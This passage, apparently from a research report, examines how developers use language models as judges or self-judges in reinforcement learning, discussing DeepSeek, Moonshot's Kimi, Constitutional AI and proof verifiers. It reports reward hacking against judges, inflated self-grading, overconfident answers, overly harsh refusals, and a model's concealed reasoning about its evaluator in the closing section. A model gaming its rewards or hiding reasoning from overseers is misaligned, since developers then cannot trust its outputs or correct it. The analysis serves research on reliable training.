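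To measure the quality of the judging, Wu and colleagues had a separate model, Kimi K2.5, judge 200 of the comparisons every ten training steps. Agreement was only moderate, with a macro F1 generally around 0.6 to 0.7, where random choices between two options would score about 0.5. It declined somewhat late in training, which suggests that the judge was drifting, though the tests limited how much harm that could do.

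The judge's prompt also included the reference repair for each task, which the agent did not have. The experiment thus shows that a model can use a known solution to rank its own failures, but it provides less evidence about how well the model would rank them without one.

### Tasks with no cheap check

Essays and legal advice have no equivalent of a compiler, so the outside check has to come from people or separate models. Both make errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

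A separate judge model doesn't change with the policy, and it may be more knowledgeable. Hiss and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, and it improved far more from a much larger model's judgments than from its own. But judges from different model families can share biases, so answers that exploit one judge may also exploit others, as they did in Zhou's experiment. A frozen judge may also become unable to tell good answers from better ones as the policy improves.

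In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested that last concern on questions about sound recordings. The reward combined a check of the final answer with a comparison of the reasoning in different rollouts. In one version, the judge making the comparisons was a copy of the policy, updated every 200 steps unless accuracy on training questions had fallen. In another, the judge was a separate, frozen model. Accuracy was 76.1% with the updated self-judge, 75.1% with the frozen judge and 74.6% with the answer check alone.

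The difference between the two judges is about ten questions on a 1,000-question test, with one training run each, so it could easily be chance. The whole gain disappeared when the self-judge was refreshed every 50 steps instead. Known answers were part of the reward throughout, so the experiment cannot show that a self-judge would be safe on tasks that have none.

People can notice a failure that no one anticipated, such as a report that sounds authoritative but has no content. But they are slow and expensive, and human labels can also contain errors. In one of Wahi's systems, the software that loaded human contract reviewers' decisions reversed some of them by mistake. The optimiser then deleted correct compliance rules to match the faulty labels. For a benchmark of code quality, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other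 39, because otherwise there would have been no benchmark. Wahi's systems optimised prompts instead of weights, but a policy in training could exploit the same faults.

Wahi recommends treating a model's judgment as advice and letting mechanical rules override it. A program can check that a quotation appears in the cited document, or that a contract contains a required clause, and reject the answer if it does not. Such checks narrow the range of errors, but a judge still has to assess whatever the rules cannot, which is usually the most important part.

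Human judgment probably costs least when used as a stopping rule. People could compare answers from the current checkpoint with those from an earlier one, without knowing which is which, and end training when they no longer prefer the newer answers. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so they would notice if the newer model won only 40% of the time. They would probably miss a win rate of 48%, and several such small declines in a row could add up to a large one unless they also compared each checkpoint with the original model.

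## What developers report about self-judging in released models

Companies that release large models also have no easy way to check essays and advice, and several have described using a model to judge them instead. They have usually either kept the judge separate from the policy or trained it on outside data.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and had models apply them in two stages.

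In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts that invited harmful replies. It criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle, rewrote it, and repeated this until it had four revisions. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

The fine-tuned model next generated two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that had only been pretrained, was given a principle and estimated the probability that each answer was the less harmful one. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people supplied 135,296 for helpfulness. A preference model trained on both sets provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

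People judged helpfulness and a model judged harm. The preference model stayed fixed while the policy trained, and the policy did not grade itself, so this report classifies the method as training on a frozen judge rather than self-reward.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But they had been told to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had tended to reward evasion.

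Bai and colleagues also reported two side effects. Models trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60% helped.

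A preference model that fits a label p exactly scores the preferred answer higher by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99% but only 0.41 for 60%. By this rough calculation, the limit greatly weakens the effect of each verdict, right or wrong.

### DeepSeek-V3's votes

The Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to self-reward with DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. Rules and test programs scored the answers they could check. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek followed the constitutional approach but combined several of V3's own judgments by vote and used the result as feedback.

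On RewardBench, V3 scored 87.0 with one judgment and 89.6 with six votes. Both scores were close to those of GPT-4o (86.7) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.7). Voting raised the score on reasoning from 84.3 to 89.2 but left the score on ordinary chat at 96.9. Voting averages out random errors but doesn't remove a bias that affects every vote.

DeepSeek credited this feedback with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but gave no figures for the same training without it. V3's published scores on open-ended questions came from comparisons by GPT-4 Turbo, so a bias shared by V3 and GPT-4 Turbo could have raised those scores without making the answers better.

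A high RewardBench score is also a limited guide to how a judge will perform in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges with 4 billion parameters by training policies of the same size on their verdicts. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, one with extra training in judging produced a policy whose rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the extra training helped throughout. In a separate test, the judge that was most accurate on fixed answer pairs did not necessarily produce the best policy.

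### Why DeepSeek-R1 limited model-based rewards

DeepSeek was more cautious with its next model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that earned reward only for correct answers and for following the required format. The researchers said they avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process.

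R1 also had to answer general questions, for which no rule could supply the reward. DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times in randomised order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs whose scores clearly differed, and balanced the set so that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on the resulting 66,000 pairs, and a second reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

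These precautions address two known biases, but the policy still learned to exploit others. In an experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage.

This is the clearest failure that any of these developers disclosed. It resembles Zhou's result with a frozen judge, but it occurred in a far larger model and damaged a skill that the helpfulness model was not meant to judge. The KL penalty probably offered little protection, because its coefficient in the first stage was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The final stage kept most of these settings.

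### How Kimi K2 criticises itself

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made self-judging a regular part of training. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that acts as both policy and critic. The process has five steps:

1. Supervised training on public and in-house preference data gives K2 an initial ability to judge.
2. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
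3. Acting as critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs against written rubrics and ranks them.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards.
5. K2's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards provide data for updating the critic, and the cycle continues.

Some rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. People write others for particular kinds of request. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. Such explanations serve a grader more than a user. K2 can weigh most of the rubrics against its own preferences, so the rubrics do not fully determine the ranking.

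For each answer, the optimiser minimises

[r − r̄ − τ × log(π/π_old)]²

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ the average reward in the group, π_old the previous policy and τ a constant. This is zero when

π/π_old = e^((r − r̄)/τ)

The formula closely resembles the earlier one for a policy whose reference keeps resetting. It limits how far the policy moves at each step, but not its total drift over many steps. Moonshot also mixes carefully selected examples into training, which gives the policy some fixed text to stay close to. Otherwise, protection against a bad reward depends mainly on the critic.

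The fifth step provides a way to correct the critic, which Yuan and colleagues' experiment lacked for its self-judge. Suppose K2 gives two answers to the earlier divisor question, 9 and 10, and the critic prefers 10. The answer key shows that the critic is wrong, so training can correct it. Kimi, Moonshot's model team, describes this as using verifiable rewards to better estimate rewards that nobody can verify.

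### Does the critic's skill transfer?

Subjective tasks, such as choosing the better of two poems, have no answer key that can be used to correct the critic. Moonshot says that learning from checkable tasks also improves the critic's judgment on subjective ones, but the company's account of the method includes no experiment that isolates this effect.

In July 2025, the finished K2 model ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from users. These votes are better evidence than another model's judgments because they reflect human preferences. But the competing models differed from K2 in data, size and training, so the ranking doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. A direct test would be to train K2 twice, updating the critic in one run and freezing it after supervised training in the other, and then have people compare the two models' answers.

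A critic that learns to detect unsupported steps in a calculation could plausibly also detect unsupported claims in an essay, but training on mathematics seems less likely to teach it which of two jokes is funnier. In the small model that Hiss and colleagues tested, self-judging was useful for arithmetic but harmful for word problems.

Some evidence also suggests that transfer is not automatic within mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. That training rewarded the models' answers, not their verdicts on proofs, so the result does not directly test Moonshot's method. But it shows that a model can become good at solving checkable problems without becoming a reliable judge of reasoning.

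Moonshot also acknowledges that K2's rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation, so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Even a critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would penalise justified doubt. Moonshot does not report how often this happens.

### Keeping a proof verifier ahead

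DeepSeekMath-V2 writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot verify directly. DeepSeek trained a separate verifier to find flaws and grade each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians supplied the first grades, and the verifier's reward was one minus the difference between its grade and theirs.

The verifier could still be rewarded for inventing a flaw, as long as it gave the flawed proof the correct grade. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses and used those ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so some of the rise could be reward inflation.

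The prover had a related problem. When it had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek changed its reward to

0.76 × verifier's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-analysis

with no reward for a response in the wrong format. The accuracy term is one minus the difference between the prover's grade and the verifier's. The table shows the reward when the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

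| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The prover loses reward when it overrates a flawed proof, unlike the models in Africa and Ting's experiment, which gained reward by giving themselves high grades. It does best by fixing the flaws before it finishes. But if the verifier misses a flaw, the prover still gets full reward when it misses the flaw too.

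As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so DeepSeek spends more computing power on verification. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks any flaws it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, that grade becomes the proof's label. If it confirms no flaws, the proof gets a 1, the top grade. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts, then uses the labels to train the next verifier.

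If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 32 analyses finds it is 1 − 0.9³² = 97%. If each analysis has a 0.1% chance, 32 of them find the flaw about 3% of the time. Extra computing power can therefore turn an unreliable verifier into a good source of labels, but only for flaws it already detects occasionally.

In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. DeepSeek says that checks showed the labels agreed well with experts. Mathematicians who graded the final competition proofs gave the model 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam and full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These scores are strong evidence that the system as a whole works, but they do not show how many more rounds the verifier could train on its own labels before the errors it misses began to affect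 the results.

In each round, DeepSeek trains the verifier first and starts the prover from a copy of it, so the two share much of their training history. The verifier is a separate, fixed judge while the prover trains, but it changes between rounds.

### What changed in 2026

Moonshot extended its approach in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Rules still score reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions. **Generative reward models**, language models that evaluate answers, now judge chat, coding, search and the documents or other products that agents create. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, detail and appearance, and their scores supplement the verified rewards. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the model being trained to exploit any one of them.

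The description of K2.5's rewards does not specify whether the current policy judges its own answers, as K2 did. For some visual puzzles, a separate model, the older K2, checks the answers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a post-training approach opposite to R1's. DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network also serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. Rubrics guide the training data, and DeepSeek says that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough.

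DeepSeek says the shared network makes scoring highly robust because the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability. In its description, DeepSeek does not compare this setup with a separate judge or explain exactly how verdicts are rewarded. That detail matters because the model can learn to grade generously if the reward for an answer also reinforces the judgment that produced the reward. Even with a sound reward for judging, each update that trains the model's answers also changes the judge.

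DeepSeek first trains specialist models this way in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then trains the final model to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the final model writes. This stage doesn't use grades as the reward, so the model cannot gain by inflating them, but it can still inherit habits that a specialist learned from a faulty judge.

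### Gaps in the record

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their model weights and fairly detailed accounts of training, but their practices are weak evidence about what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic do today. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation and model-generated data among Anthropic's sources, but those categories are too broad to show whether Claude graded its own training answers.

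Anthropic has disclosed problems with grading during the training of Claude Mythos, one of its 2026 models. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the reward code accidentally had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning cases. Anthropic was unsure how much this affected the model. It also found that the model sometimes reasoned during training about how an evaluator would score its work, without writing that reasoning down. In at least one case this involved deliberate concealment. The analysis discusses graders in general and does not identify Claude as the grader.

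A company may use self-judging without disclosing it, so a lack of disclosure is not evidence that it avoids the practice. Companies also have little reason to publish failed runs, and developers usually stop, adjust or restart training many times before releasing a model. A successful release can therefore follow several unreported collapses that the developers caught in time. Even the disclosure about R1 contains only a short explanation and one pair of curves, with no comparison of different judges, so other developers cannot use it to work out how many training steps would be safe for their own models.
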